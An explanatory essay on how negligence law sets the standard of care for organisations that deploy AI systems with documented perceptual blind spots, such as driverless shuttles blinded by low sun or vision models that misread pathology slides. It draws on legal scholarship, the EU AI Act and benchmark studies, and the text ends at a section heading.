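# The Standard of Care for Deploying AI with Known Perceptual Blind Spots

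## The question and the negligence law behind it

In negligence law, the standard of care is how careful someone must be when they owe others a duty of care. Courts developed it for coachmen, doctors, factory owners and drivers. Organisations now use AI systems in many of the same settings, and some of these systems have perceptual blind spots that their makers have already documented.

Suppose a company buys driverless shuttles and their driving software to run a service between a railway station and a business park. The supplier's operating manual warns that the cameras can miss pedestrians when the sun is low. The first shuttle leaves at seven in the morning, so for part of the year the shuttles drive into a low sun while people cross in front of them. What must the company do before it starts the service, and what must it keep doing while the service runs? It could cancel the early departures,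 slow the shuttles down, change the route, add a sensor that does not depend on daylight, put an attendant on board, or ignore the warning and change nothing.

The low-sun failure is a perceptual blind spot, meaning an identifiable class of conditions in which a system fails to detect, recognise or report something that is there. It is known because the company has the manual. A court would very likely treat the company as knowing about the blind spot even if nobody there had opened the manual.

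### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose that at twenty to eight on a clear October morning a shuttle hits a woman on a crossing and breaks her leg. To win damages in negligence, in England or the United States, she has to establish four elements:

- **Duty:** the company owed her a duty of care.
- **Breach:** the company was less careful than the standard of care required.
- **Causation:** the breach caused her injury.
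- **Damage:** she suffered harm of a kind that the law compensates. A broken leg qualifies; a moment's fright at a near miss usually does not.

A claim against a plainly careless company can still fail on causation. The woman must show that a precaution the company left out would probably have prevented her injury. If the morning had been overcast, the company's failure to act on the low-sun warning would not have caused it. Causation is often hard to prove in practice, because somebody has to reconstruct what the cameras registered. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, explains that where a defendant's own breach has made proof difficult, an English court can read the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Mandagere, a barrister, was summarising a legal statement on AI harms by English lawyers, who think courts may do the same where a developer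 failed to record inputs it should have recorded. An operator that should have kept camera logs but did not could face the same treatment.

The company will also struggle to defend itself by arguing that the software acted independently. The English lawyers compare an autonomous system to a child, whose acts usually do not break the chain of causation. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites a California statute that bars defendants from pleading an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

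### Duty and standard

The company will rarely succeed in denying that it owed a duty of care. Anyone who puts vehicles on a public road creates a risk of physical injury to the people using it, and English and American courts have long recognised a duty in that situation. Ramakrishnan describes American negligence law as governing all activities that pose foreseeable risks of injury to others. For economic loss and emotional distress, however, a duty arises only in narrow circumstances.

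So the warning in the manual mainly affects what care the company owes the woman, and hardly affects whether it owes her any. In American courts, the judge decides whether a duty exists, and the jury usually decides whether the defendant fell below the standard. Both countries word the standard the same way in every case, roughly as the care that a reasonable person would take in the circumstances, so what it requires depends mostly on those circumstances, including any documented limitation. Mandagere notes that a negligence claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure hard to predict. A company that had a written warning of that very failure can't use this defense.

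American lawyers often weigh risk against precaution using the Hand formula, named after Judge Learned Hand, who set it out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under the formula, omitting a precaution is negligent when its burden is less than the probability of harm times the size of the harm, or B < PL. For the shuttles, B might be the cost of cancelling the early departures, and the manual gives the company reason to put P higher on a sunny morning than at noon. Other shuttle operators' practices are evidence of what counts as reasonable care, but they do not settle the question. American courts take this principle from *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 decision about tugs without radios.

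### Developer, deployer and user

The developer of the driving software chose its training images, and the deployer, here the shuttle company, chose to run it on this route at this hour. There may also be a human user who works with the system from moment to moment, such as an attendant with a stop button or a supervisor watching video from a control room. In a hospital, the developer would be the firm that trained a model to read scans, the deployer would be the hospital that bought it, and the user would be the radiologist who looks at its output. One firm can be both developer and deployer, such as a robotaxi company that runs its own software in its fleet.

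Each party's responsibility depends largely on what it could have done. Mark Geistfeld, a tort scholar at New York University, applied this reasoning to general-purpose models, which other firms adapt and build on, in a May 2026 interview for Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus*. Only the original developer can choose the data for the basic training, so it has to be responsible for that data. The firms that put the system into service are responsible for monitoring it, because they can see how people use it. By the same reasoning, the shuttle company cannot be at fault for failing to retrain the cameras, but it could be at fault for the timetable, which only it sets.

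A developer and a hospital can both be responsible for harm from the same tool. In the English lawyers' example of a tool that misreads scans, Mandagere reports, the developer may owe a duty if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, that radiologists would find them hard to detect, and that they would cause harm. The hospital still owes its patients a duty, which in England is non-delegable, meaning that it stays with the hospital whoever does the work. A health service trust therefore cannot answer a patient's claim by pointing to a defect in a diagnostic tool it bought.

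Mandagere's list of non-delegable duties also includes operations on the highway that create dangers for people using it. English courts have applied that category to work such as soldering beside the road, but not to ordinary driving. Whether it would cover a driverless shuttle with a documented weakness is an open question. If it did, the company would be liable for the supplier's negligence as well as its own.

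### Conduct and product

The woman might also have a products liability claim against the supplier. In a negligence case the court judges whether the defendant acted as a reasonable person would have, whereas in a products liability case it judges whether the product was defective. For some kinds of defect, the injured person need not prove that anyone was careless. Geistfeld says in the Consumer Finance Monitor interview that the two differ because a manufacturer's safety decisions are built into a physical object, so a court can assess the object without examining the manufacturer's behaviour.

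Software fits this scheme badly. According to Ramakrishnan, no American state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service, and ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. In some early decisions about social media, courts treated the content of information as a service and the method of delivering it as more like a product. Geistfeld objects that an AI model's output is always information, so the distinction settles very little. In the abstract of a later article, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Geistfeld on When Information Functions as a Product* (2026), Geistfeld writes that courts ask whether AI outputs function like tangible products, and that this approach still lacks a foundation. In the EU, the 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software as a product.

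How courts classify the software matters much more to the supplier than to the shuttle company. Products liability applies to those who sell or distribute products commercially, and the company sells rides. Its decision to send out a shuttle at 7:40 is conduct, to be judged under negligence law whatever the software's classification.

### Three candidate answers

The question is how a documented limitation affects the care that the company must take. One possibility is that it lowers the standard, excusing a less capable actor from what others must achieve. Under that standard, if the cameras cannot pick people out against a low sun, the company would only have to run the shuttles as well as anyone could with such cameras.

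Under a compensating standard, by contrast, the company must take extra precautions because its cameras are weak at that hour. It might have to lower the vehicle's speed, provide an attendant, or perhaps suspend service until the sun is higher, though the operator of a better system could skip these precautions.

Under a fixed standard, every system must reach a set level of performance, such as that of a competent human driver. The weakness neither excuses the company nor requires it to take extra precautions. A shuttle that cannot reach the required level in low sun fails the standard, regardless of what is in its manual.

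The choice of standard determines which side wants the manual in evidence. Under a lowered standard, the company's lawyers would produce it to show how little anyone could expect of the cameras. Under a compensating standard, the woman's lawyers would produce it to show that the company had notice. Under a fixed standard, neither side would strictly need it.

At first sight, the lowered standard looks weakest for a deployer, because the company chose both the tool with the limitation and when to use it. The compensating standard fits better with B < PL, since a higher probability of harm justifies a more burdensome precaution. But it has an awkward side effect. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage the leading AI developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. If anything a supplier writes in a manual can later help a claimant, the supplier has a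 reason to write less, and the deployer then learns less about what it is buying.

In the Consumer Finance Monitor interview, Geistfeld suggested something close to a fixed standard for certain AI agents. Where an agent shares an environment with people and simply replaces human labour, courts might hold it to the care of a reasonable human being, which they could do without looking inside the model. He offered this as a plausible starting point, with online transactions in mind. Driverless vehicles also share an environment with people, but human care may be too low a standard for them because many people want them in the hope that they will be safer than human drivers.

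### Where the law stands

No general rule on AI determines which of these answers applies. The EU's AI Act imposes obligations on deployers of high-risk systems but does not give injured people a claim for damages, and the European Commission dropped its proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. Each member state's law still governs questions of fault.

The fullest guidance in England is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, the legal statement that Mandagere summarised. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology, published the final text on 7 July 2026. The statement is not binding (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026), but courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities (Whittaker, *Who is liable if AI goes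 wrong*). Mandagere reports that, to decide breach, a court will often need to examine what AI the defendant deployed and tested, whether it took reasonable steps to select a model, and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. The shuttle company could have selected its vehicle reasonably, by buying the best on the market, and still be in breach for running it at sunrise.

The American counterpart is at an earlier stage. The American Law Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose restatements of the common law carry great weight in US courts. In October 2024, its Council approved a project called *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, which Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan are drafting as its reporters. It is a set of principles because there were too few decided cases to restate. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*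 gives the project's scope as physical harm, meaning bodily injury and property damage.

The American Law Institute's members did not vote on any part of the project at their May 2026 meeting, and the *ALI Reporter* (2026) lists it as ongoing. The institute put the latest draft, which is preliminary, on the agenda of a meeting of advisers and members on 30 October 2026. Drafts at this stage circulate only among members and participants, and they do not represent the institute's position until its Council and then its membership approve them. Geistfeld expects the whole project to take a decade, and courts to cite drafts long before then.

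Even if approved, the first instalment might not resolve the shuttle company's question. Geistfeld told Consumer Finance Monitor that the drafters are starting with those who distribute, provide or release AI systems, and are leaving those who injure others by using one for a second round. A company that buys a driving system and runs it on a public road looks more like a user than a distributor.

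Scholars disagree about whether a single rule is desirable. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026) that it is not. They observe that tort law moved over centuries from a patchwork of rules towards a nearly uniform standard of care, and they think AI calls for the reverse. In their view, treating all AI as a product, treating all of it as a service, or granting all of it immunity would more often than not prove unworkable. They would apply negligence, products liability, strict liability or special legislation depending on the use, the harm and the setting. Sharkey had earlier put more weight on a single regime, writing in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that few approaches held as much promise as products liability.

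Ramakrishnan argues against the specialised regimes, at least for foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Strict liability and products liability each rest on assumptions about a particular kind of activity, but one foundation model can engage in almost any kind. Negligence is general enough to cover them all. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further and would leave nearly everything to existing general law, arguing that legislators cannot predict how a technology will develop and that large firms tend to capture the rules.

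The dispute is narrower for a deployer whose system has a documented blind spot, because Abraham and Sharkey include negligence in their list of regimes, and a decision about where and when to run a shuttle is a natural candidate for it. They also argue that the opacity of AI systems is a smaller obstacle than many scholars suppose, because the test of reasonable conduct is objective and does not depend on how a machine reached its decision. The woman on the crossing has to show that the company had reason to expect the cameras to miss her and that a reasonable operator would have done something about it, but she does not have to explain why they missed her.

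## What a perceptual blind spot is and how common they remain

Every camera system misses some pedestrians. Often the misses follow no pattern that anyone can find, so nobody can predict the next one, and a manual can give at most an average rate. The low-sun failure is different because the supplier could describe the dangerous conditions before anyone got hurt. A person can recognise "low sun ahead" in advance, which would not be possible if the description were only "the occasions on which the software fails".

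An average miss rate can hide a blind spot almost completely. Suppose 1% of a shuttle's encounters with pedestrians happen in low sun, and its software misses 20% of people in low sun but only 0.1% at other times. The overall miss rate is then 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.3%, even though about two-thirds of the misses happen in low sun.

Taking repeated images works well against random error but does little against a blind spot. A camera might take ten frames while a pedestrian steps off the kerb. If each frame had an independent 10% chance of missing her, the chance of missing her in all ten would be one in ten billion. But glare can spoil all ten frames at once, in which case the misses are not independent and the chance of missing her is much higher.

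A company that can identify the dangerous conditions can limit its precautions to them, which changes the result under the Hand formula. Slowing every shuttle all day to address a 0.3% miss rate is a heavy burden. Slowing them only for the hour or so of low sun is a much lighter burden and addresses most of the risk. Causation is also easier to prove when the conditions at the crossing match those in the manual. Random errors can matter in law too, because a high enough average rate could make it careless to use the system at all, but they leave the company few options short of replacing it.

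### Four kinds of blind spot

A system can fail to report something in front of it in at least four ways:

- **Signal loss:** the sensor receives nothing usable. Glare or fog hides the woman on the crossing, and no software could find her in what is left of the image.
- **Misreading:** the signal arrives, but the software interprets it wrongly. The image shows the woman clearly, but she is carrying a large sheet of cardboard and the software classifies her as a sign.
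- **Task-induced omission:** the model could report the thing but leaves it out because someone gave it a narrow task. A hospital asks a model to assess a lung nodule, and the answer does not mention a collapsed lung on the same scan.
- **Undetected degradation:** the system's perception has got worse and nothing in the system registers it. Mud covers half the lens, and the software goes on reporting an empty road.

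Undetected degradation often occurs together with another failure. A shuttle that loses its view in glare has suffered signal loss, and if it carries on at full speed instead of stopping, it has suffered undetected degradation as well. US regulators have looked for this combination in crashes of Teslas in low visibility.

The distinctions help show who could have prevented an accident. A deployer can deal with signal loss by adding lights or a different sensor, or by keeping the system off the road. Usually only the developer can retrain a model that misreads. Whoever writes the instructions, often the deployer, can widen them to prevent omissions.

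### Pedestrians in the dark

Automatic emergency braking gives some of the clearest measurements, because testers can change the lighting and the pedestrian's clothing while keeping everything else the same. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, drove three small SUVs from the 2023 model year at 40 km/h towards an adult mannequin on a crosswalk. They tested with no street lighting, at 10 lux, and at 20 lux, which US federal guidance recommends for crosswalks. The mannequin wore black, white, black with a reflective running jacket, or black with reflective strips at the joints.

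The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of 167 trials. The Mazda hit it in 88% of its trials, the Honda in 84% and the Subaru in 2%. On an unlit road, the Honda did not slow for a mannequin in black with low beams, but slowed by 40% before impact with high beams. The Mazda slowed by 30% with low beams, 68% with high beams, and 84% with low beams under 20 lux of street lighting. Since extra light helped, these failures look largely like signal loss.

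The reflective strips help human drivers recognise a moving person, but neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for them at any level of street lighting. Kidd and Spivey suspect that the systems misread the strips as separate pieces instead of a human figure, but their tests could not confirm this. A deployer who installed street lights in response to a warning about darkness would not have helped a person wearing the strips.

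These percentages apply only to the three vehicles Kidd and Spivey tested, not to cars in general. Kidd and Spivey ran no tests of statistical significance, and they stopped testing a condition early when a car repeatedly failed to respond or repeatedly stopped in time. But the weakness also appears in crash records. They cite earlier research in which pedestrian braking systems cut police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27% overall, with no such benefit on unlit roads at night.

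Newer cars are better at avoiding pedestrians in the dark. AAA, the American motoring club, tested four cars from the 2024 and 2025 model years for its *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025), driving them at 25 mph toward a pedestrian target crossing the road. The systems avoided 60% of collisions at night, up from 0% in AAA's 2019 tests. AAA also dressed the target in the high-visibility clothing that road workers and emergency crews wear. The cars avoided it 95% of the time by day, but at night the clothing's effect ranged from better avoidance to complete loss of detection, so this blind spot most affects people who work in the road.

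### Images that general-purpose models misread

General-purpose AI models now do much of the visual work that used to need a dedicated system. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, September 2026) reports results for six leading models on 34 visual capabilities, drawn from 55 benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the strongest overall. The table gives some of its scores, along with scores for people and for a specialised or earlier AI model where the researchers had them. The measures differ from row to row, but higher is always better.

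| Capability | GPT-6 Astra | People | Specialised or earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual mathematics | 92.5 | 78.7 | – |
| Reading text in images | 98.1 | 98.0 | – |
| 2D spatial reasoning | 96.0 | 95.8 | – |
| Reasoning about driving scenes | 80.8 | 88.1 | 73.1 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 | 61.1 |
| Locating objects in satellite and aerial images | 26.4 | – | 75.5 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 82.0 | 57.1 |

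The pathology test required models to find cell nuclei and name their types. All six models scored between 14.1 and 23.8, though a hospital that knew only the first three rows might expect the model to read a tissue slide competently. The scoring gives each type equal weight, so a model cannot do well by getting only the common ones right. Rasheed and colleagues observed that models could often find and outline the nuclei accurately but struggled to tell the types apart. This failure is hard for a user to spot because an accurately outlined nucleus can still have the wrong label.

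Blind spots also vary from model to model. On ordinary object detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 89.1 and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 31.1, compared with 78.4 for the specialised detector. A deployer therefore needs results for the model it plans to use.

Other weaknesses appear across subjects. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ActiveVision, a test with 85 items in 17 tasks that nobody can do at a glance, such as tracing a rope through a tangle or finding which shapes differ between two panels. Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per item. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% overall and zero on 11 of the tasks. Fable 5 scored 3.5%.

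The errors followed patterns that could be described in a manual. Models undercounted, and they missed a larger share in more crowded scenes. Asked to list differences between two panels, GPT-5.5 at its three highest effort settings missed every real difference and raised no false alarms. On a production line, such output for defective parts would look the same as output for faultless ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the models that Zhang and colleagues tested, so these scores describe the models of mid-2026. Results from October suggest that newer models see better but remain well behind people. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu et al., 2026) tested 25 models on 522 questions about what a picture or video implies, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%, compared with 30.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.1 scored 40.8%, compared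 with 34.5% for its predecessor, Fable 5. People scored 93.1%.

These scores don't measure how often a deployed system would fail. Zhang and colleagues designed tasks that can't be solved with a quick look, and Rasheed and colleagues favoured benchmarks on which models still had room to improve. The tests show that particular weaknesses exist, but a hospital or a shuttle company would still have to find out how often they affect its own work.

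### What a narrow question leaves out

Models can also fail to mention things they are able to report. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, borrowed the idea from psychology. In a well-known experiment, people counting basketball passes failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit. In a later version, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a gorilla that researchers had added.

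Shin measured the equivalent in AI by giving a model the same item twice, once with an open instruction and once with a narrow task. For model *m* and item *i*, the gap is

IG(*m*, *i*) = R_open(*m*, *i*) − R_task(*m*, *i*)

where each R is 1 if the model reports the dangerous finding and 0 if it does not. Shin estimated a model's overall gap using only items where R_open is 1. If a model cannot report the finding even when the question is open, the item does not count, because the failure might be one of ability. The result is the share of reportable findings that disappears when the task is narrow.

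In the main experiment, 64 written radiology scenarios each described a lung nodule and a second, dangerous finding, such as air trapped in the chest and compressing a lung. Given an open instruction, the four models tested reported the second finding almost every time. When Shin asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, that rate fell by 47 to 92 percentage points, to 8% for GPT-4o, 9% for GPT-4o mini, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 53% for Claude Haiku 4.5. When told to report only the nodule, none of the models reported the second finding.

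Shin argues that when a model reports only the nodule, the patient is in danger whether or not the model was following instructions, and points out that the people counting passes were following instructions too. A deployer who uses the instructions as a defense comes close to admitting responsibility, because a hospital that writes "assess the nodule" into its system has created the omission itself and can remove it by rewriting the instruction.

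The pattern also appeared with images, though less uniformly. Shin placed a yellow star or a faint disc on chest images and asked models to count the ribs. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never mentioned the star, while the two Claude models mentioned it about half the time. These results may not apply to signs of disease, which look different from a star. A later check of the 12 source images also found duplicates and two that were not X-rays, but leaving these out did not change the direction of the results.

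Several of the models were old by the time of the experiments in June 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Shin added in a smaller test, date from 2025, and both omitted nearly everything outside the narrow task. Claude Opus 4.8, the newest model, reported the dangerous finding in 83% to 96% of cases, even when the instruction forbade it to mention anything else. So developers can apparently train away much of this blind spot, and a deployer cannot know whether its own model has it without testing.

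### Describing an image that never arrived

In the most extreme form of undetected degradation, a model receives no image and describes one anyway. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models questions about images in 20 subject areas without attaching any images. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the prompts included instructions of a kind testers commonly use, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

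The invented answers could harm patients. The researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, without supplying the image. "Normal" was a common answer, but more of the answers were diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma. If a patient's photograph of a mole fails to upload, the patient could receive a cancer diagnosis based on nothing. The deployer can prevent this failure with a few lines of code that check whether a file has arrived. Detecting an image that arrived but is too blurred to use is harder.

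This behaviour also casts doubt on some of the good test results. Asadi and colleagues ran six standard benchmarks with the images removed, and four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. Medical benchmarks were among the easiest to answer without images. They then trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

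Rasheed and colleagues' 55 benchmarks include a medical test that Asadi and colleagues found could be answered largely without images. GPT-6 Astra's high score for medical understanding, 86.0, may therefore come partly from clues in the wording. A hospital relying on such a score should ask what the model scores without the images. ActiveVision and *Humanity's Sixth Sense* both pass that check, since without images GPT-5.5 scored 2.4% on ActiveVision and GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6% on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*.

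### What has improved

AI models have become much better at describing ordinary scenes. Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, compared nine models from 2017 to 2025 on 200 images, half of them film frames of complicated social situations. On the film frames, the four older models did much worse than even the lowest-ranked human descriptions, while the five newer models matched the highest-ranked. Failures to detect an object, misidentifications and invented objects had almost disappeared. However, each description was a single sentence about what was happening, so the test rewards getting the gist and would reveal little about whether models notice small details at the edge of a picture.

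Gains in reading, spatial reasoning and night-time braking mean that a documented limitation can quickly go out of date. A warning about a 2019 car or a 2024 model may no longer describe the current version. But better average performance can make the remaining blind spots harder to notice, since a user who has seen the system get a thousand ordinary images right has little reason to suspect the next one.

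### Whether a second AI would catch the error

An obvious precaution is to have a second model check the first. If each model misses 10% of hazards and their errors are independent, only 1% of hazards will get past both. If they miss the same hazards, 10% will still get through.

There is good reason to doubt that different models' errors are independent. Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers into 11 causes, such as misjudging size or missing a decisive visual clue. On questions that at least five models got wrong, a median of 80% of the failures had the same cause. Similarly, on five of ActiveVision's 17 tasks, none of the six models solved a single item, so a vote among them could not have produced a correct answer.

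The 80% figure covers only questions that several models got wrong, and it compares only the models that failed, so it does not mean that a second model will miss 80% of what the first one misses. Some of the agreement also comes from the questions themselves. If a question asks whether a car fits into a gap, most wrong answers will involve misjudging size. The finding is evidence of shared weaknesses, but it does not give the probability that two particular systems will fail together.

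In Shin's experiment, a second model restored every dangerous finding that the first had left out. GPT-4o mini was given a narrow task in 24 of the radiology scenarios and never reported the dangerous finding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received the report and the original description of the scan, with an open instruction to flag anything critical that was missing. On 24 matching scenarios with no second danger, it raised three false alerts (12%), a rate that could become a nuisance across thousands of scans. The second model succeeded because it was asked a wider question. But both models worked from written descriptions that already stated the finding, so the experiment did not test whether the second model could have found a collapsed lung in an X-ray.

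Letting a model look at an image again helps with only some errors. Guo and colleagues let models crop and enlarge images with software tools for 388 of their questions. Across four pairings of model and software, failures from missed clues fell from 154 to 110. Depth errors, in which a model treats objects that overlap in a flat image as lined up in space, only fell from 102 to 101, since enlarging a photograph does not add the missing distance information.

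A second model on the shuttle company's camera feed would receive the same glare. A different kind of sensor is more promising, but it could still fail. Two of the three cars in Kidd and Spivey's tests had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that never slowed for the reflective strips had radar. Before relying on a camera paired with another sensor, the company would need to run both systems together into a low sun and count how often both miss a pedestrian.

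## When a blind spot counts as known

Negligence law holds a defendant responsible for what it should have known as well as for what it knew. If the shuttle company never runs that trial and a shuttle then hits someone at sunrise, the company may still be liable, even though nobody there knew how often the cameras and the second sensor fail together.

### Actual and constructive knowledge

A company has actual knowledge of a blind spot if the relevant people at the company are aware of it. It has constructive knowledge if they are unaware but a reasonable company in the same position would have found out. Either kind can support a finding of breach. The difference matters more for punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. American courts generally reserve them for conduct worse than carelessness, such as going ahead despite a danger the defendant knew about.

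The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* defines two standards that don't require actual knowledge. A person has "reason to know" a fact if a reasonable person would infer it from the information they already have. A person "should know" a fact if a reasonable person would discover it while carrying out a duty to someone else. Because the shuttle company had the manual, which warned about low sun, it at least had reason to know about the failure. If the manual had contained no warning, but one test drive on a sunny morning would have revealed the failure, the company should have known about it.

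The English case *Stokes v Guest, Keen and Nettlefold* (1968) concerned a factory worker who died of a cancer caused by contact with oil. The judge said that employers must keep reasonably abreast of developing knowledge about risks, and that an employer who knows more than most may have to take more precautions. By the same reasoning, a court would expect a robotaxi firm with its own vision researchers to know more than a company that runs four shuttles.

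### From a written warning to a late discovery

The warning in the manual is the easiest case. If the company's maintenance engineer read it, the company probably has actual knowledge, even if the person who wrote the timetable never heard of it. American agency law treats a company as knowing what its employees learn that matters to their jobs. In *Stokes*, the factory's doctor knew about the cancer risk, and the employer was liable for the doctor's failure to act on it.

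A published benchmark on a similar model is harder to judge. A hospital might use a general-purpose model to name cell types on pathology slides when the only published scores are for other models. All six models that Rasheed and colleagues tested performed badly at this task, so a reasonable hospital would suspect that its own model does too. Their results for ordinary object detection give much less guidance because the leading models differed widely. Those results would give a hospital good reason to test its model, but it would not yet know of a blind spot.

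How widely a finding has circulated also matters. *Data-Informed Duties in AI Development* (Pasquale, 2019) noted that researchers had documented face recognition's failures on people of colour, and that doctors and computer scientists already feared similar failures in software that examines skin. A clinic buying such software in 2026 could hardly argue that the problem was unforeseeable, though it could argue this about a problem reported only in a technical paper published the week before the accident.

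Next, suppose the developer found the low-sun failure in an internal test and never told the shuttle company. The developer has actual knowledge, but the company does not automatically acquire it, because the developer's engineers are not its employees or agents. Still, a reasonable buyer of a driverless shuttle would ask how it performs in low sun, and would treat a refusal to answer as a reason for caution. If the developer answered falsely and the company had no reason to doubt the answer, the company has a good defence to a claim of carelessness, at least until its own shuttles start failing to detect people. A firm that both develops and operates its system can't use this defence.

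A notice that "performance may vary" applies equally to noon and sunrise, so it does not help the company decide which departures to cancel. At most, it obliges the company to ask what makes performance vary. If the company asks and gets a useful answer, it has actual knowledge. If it never asks, a claimant can argue that it should have known what it would have learned by asking.

Sometimes nobody could reasonably have discovered the failure before deployment. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two patients were paralysed after a hospital gave them spinal anaesthetics in 1947. Disinfectant had seeped into the glass ampoules through cracks too fine to see, a danger nobody recognised at the time. The English Court of Appeal found no negligence, though one of the judges added that by 1954 it would be negligent not to realise the danger. Similarly, a deployer that discovers a blind spot in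 March may have a good defence for an accident in February, but not for one in April if it has changed nothing.

### How specific the knowledge must be

Negligence law does not usually require a defendant to have foreseen the exact accident. In *Negligence & AI*, Och (2026), a litigator, expects American claimants to point to widely recognised categories of AI risk, such as bias, overreliance and data drift (when a system's inputs come to differ from its training data). Och says courts will often ask whether a reasonable company should have anticipated the category and taken proportionate steps.

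Knowledge of a blind spot is specific enough when it would have led a reasonable deployer to do something different. Everyone knows that cameras sometimes miss people, and if that were enough, every blind spot would count as known and the distinction between documented and undocumented limitations would disappear. That general knowledge might justify a speed limit or an attendant, but a company that had nothing more specific is not careless for failing to change its timetable. Knowing that its own cameras miss people in low sun would justify that change.

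Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Operational Agency* that the autonomy of modern AI can obscure whether a harm was foreseeable, which liability depends on. They worry mainly about systems that pursue broad goals by devising their own plans. Foreseeability is easier to establish for a documented perceptual failure, because somebody has already described the conditions in which it happens.

### Updates and incident reports

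A company's knowledge can change after launch, and the care it owes changes with it. Suppose an attendant reports that a shuttle braked late for a cyclist at sunrise. One report could reflect a random error, but three from the same stretch of road at the same hour look like a blind spot. The company will notice this pattern only if somebody collects and compares the reports, but it should have known about the pattern even if nobody did.

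A deployer still has to deal with a known error after reporting it to the supplier. Pasquale cites research on electronic health record contracts, some of which protect the vendor from liability for software errors even after customers have repeatedly reported them. A vendor with that protection has less reason to fix an error quickly, and in the meantime the hospital knows about the error and is still using the software on patients.

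A software update can make old knowledge unreliable, because it may fix the low-sun failure or introduce a new one that nobody has looked for. A careful company would repeat its low-sun trial after any update that affects perception, and could reasonably restore the seven o'clock departure if the results were good. It also needs to record which version each shuttle was running. Och points out that updates and retraining make it harder to tell which system caused a particular injury.

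### The EU's rules on instructions and monitoring

Regulation can create knowledge by forcing information from developers to deployers. The EU AI Act does this for high-risk systems. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, requires their instructions for use to include:

- the accuracy that the developer has tested and that users can expect, with any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it;
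- any known or foreseeable circumstance of intended use, or of reasonably foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people.

A notice that "performance may vary" would not satisfy these requirements. The list covers foreseeable circumstances as well as known ones, so a developer cannot keep it short just by doing little testing.

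Deployers have matching duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, monitor how the system operates, and, in most cases, keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. If they "have reason to consider" that using a system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must suspend its use and tell the supplier and the authorities without undue delay. They must report serious incidents immediately. A deployer that has followed the instructions exactly can therefore still breach Article 26 if its own experience shows that the instructions are not enough.

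The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as many medical devices. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Suppliers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. A private clinic could therefore use a diagnostic tool bought in early 2028 for years without either article applying to it.

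Articles 13 and 26 of the EU AI Act will not apply directly to the shuttle company. The Act treats some vehicle AI as high-risk but leaves the detailed requirements to vehicle law. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs advises car makers that only certain provisions of the Act apply directly to such systems, and those two articles are not among them.

### Listing hazardous conditions

Vehicle engineers have their own method of identifying blind spots. ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a camera that works exactly as designed can still be unable to see into the sun.

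Engineers who follow the standard look for triggering conditions, which are features that can set off hazardous behaviour, such as glare or an unusual pedestrian outline. They divide driving situations into four groups by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then try to shrink the two hazardous groups. For a known hazardous situation, they can improve the design or narrow the operating limits so that the vehicle no longer enters it. Unknown hazardous situations are harder to address because engineers must first find them through analysis, simulation and test drives. They keep monitoring once the vehicles are on the road.

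The unknown group roughly corresponds to the legal idea of constructive knowledge. A developer should have known about a hazardous situation that reasonable testing would have uncovered. The standard is voluntary and addresses developers more than operators, but a developer that follows it will have a list of triggering conditions. A bus company buying shuttles could ask for that list before signing the contract.

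### Why liability might discourage testing

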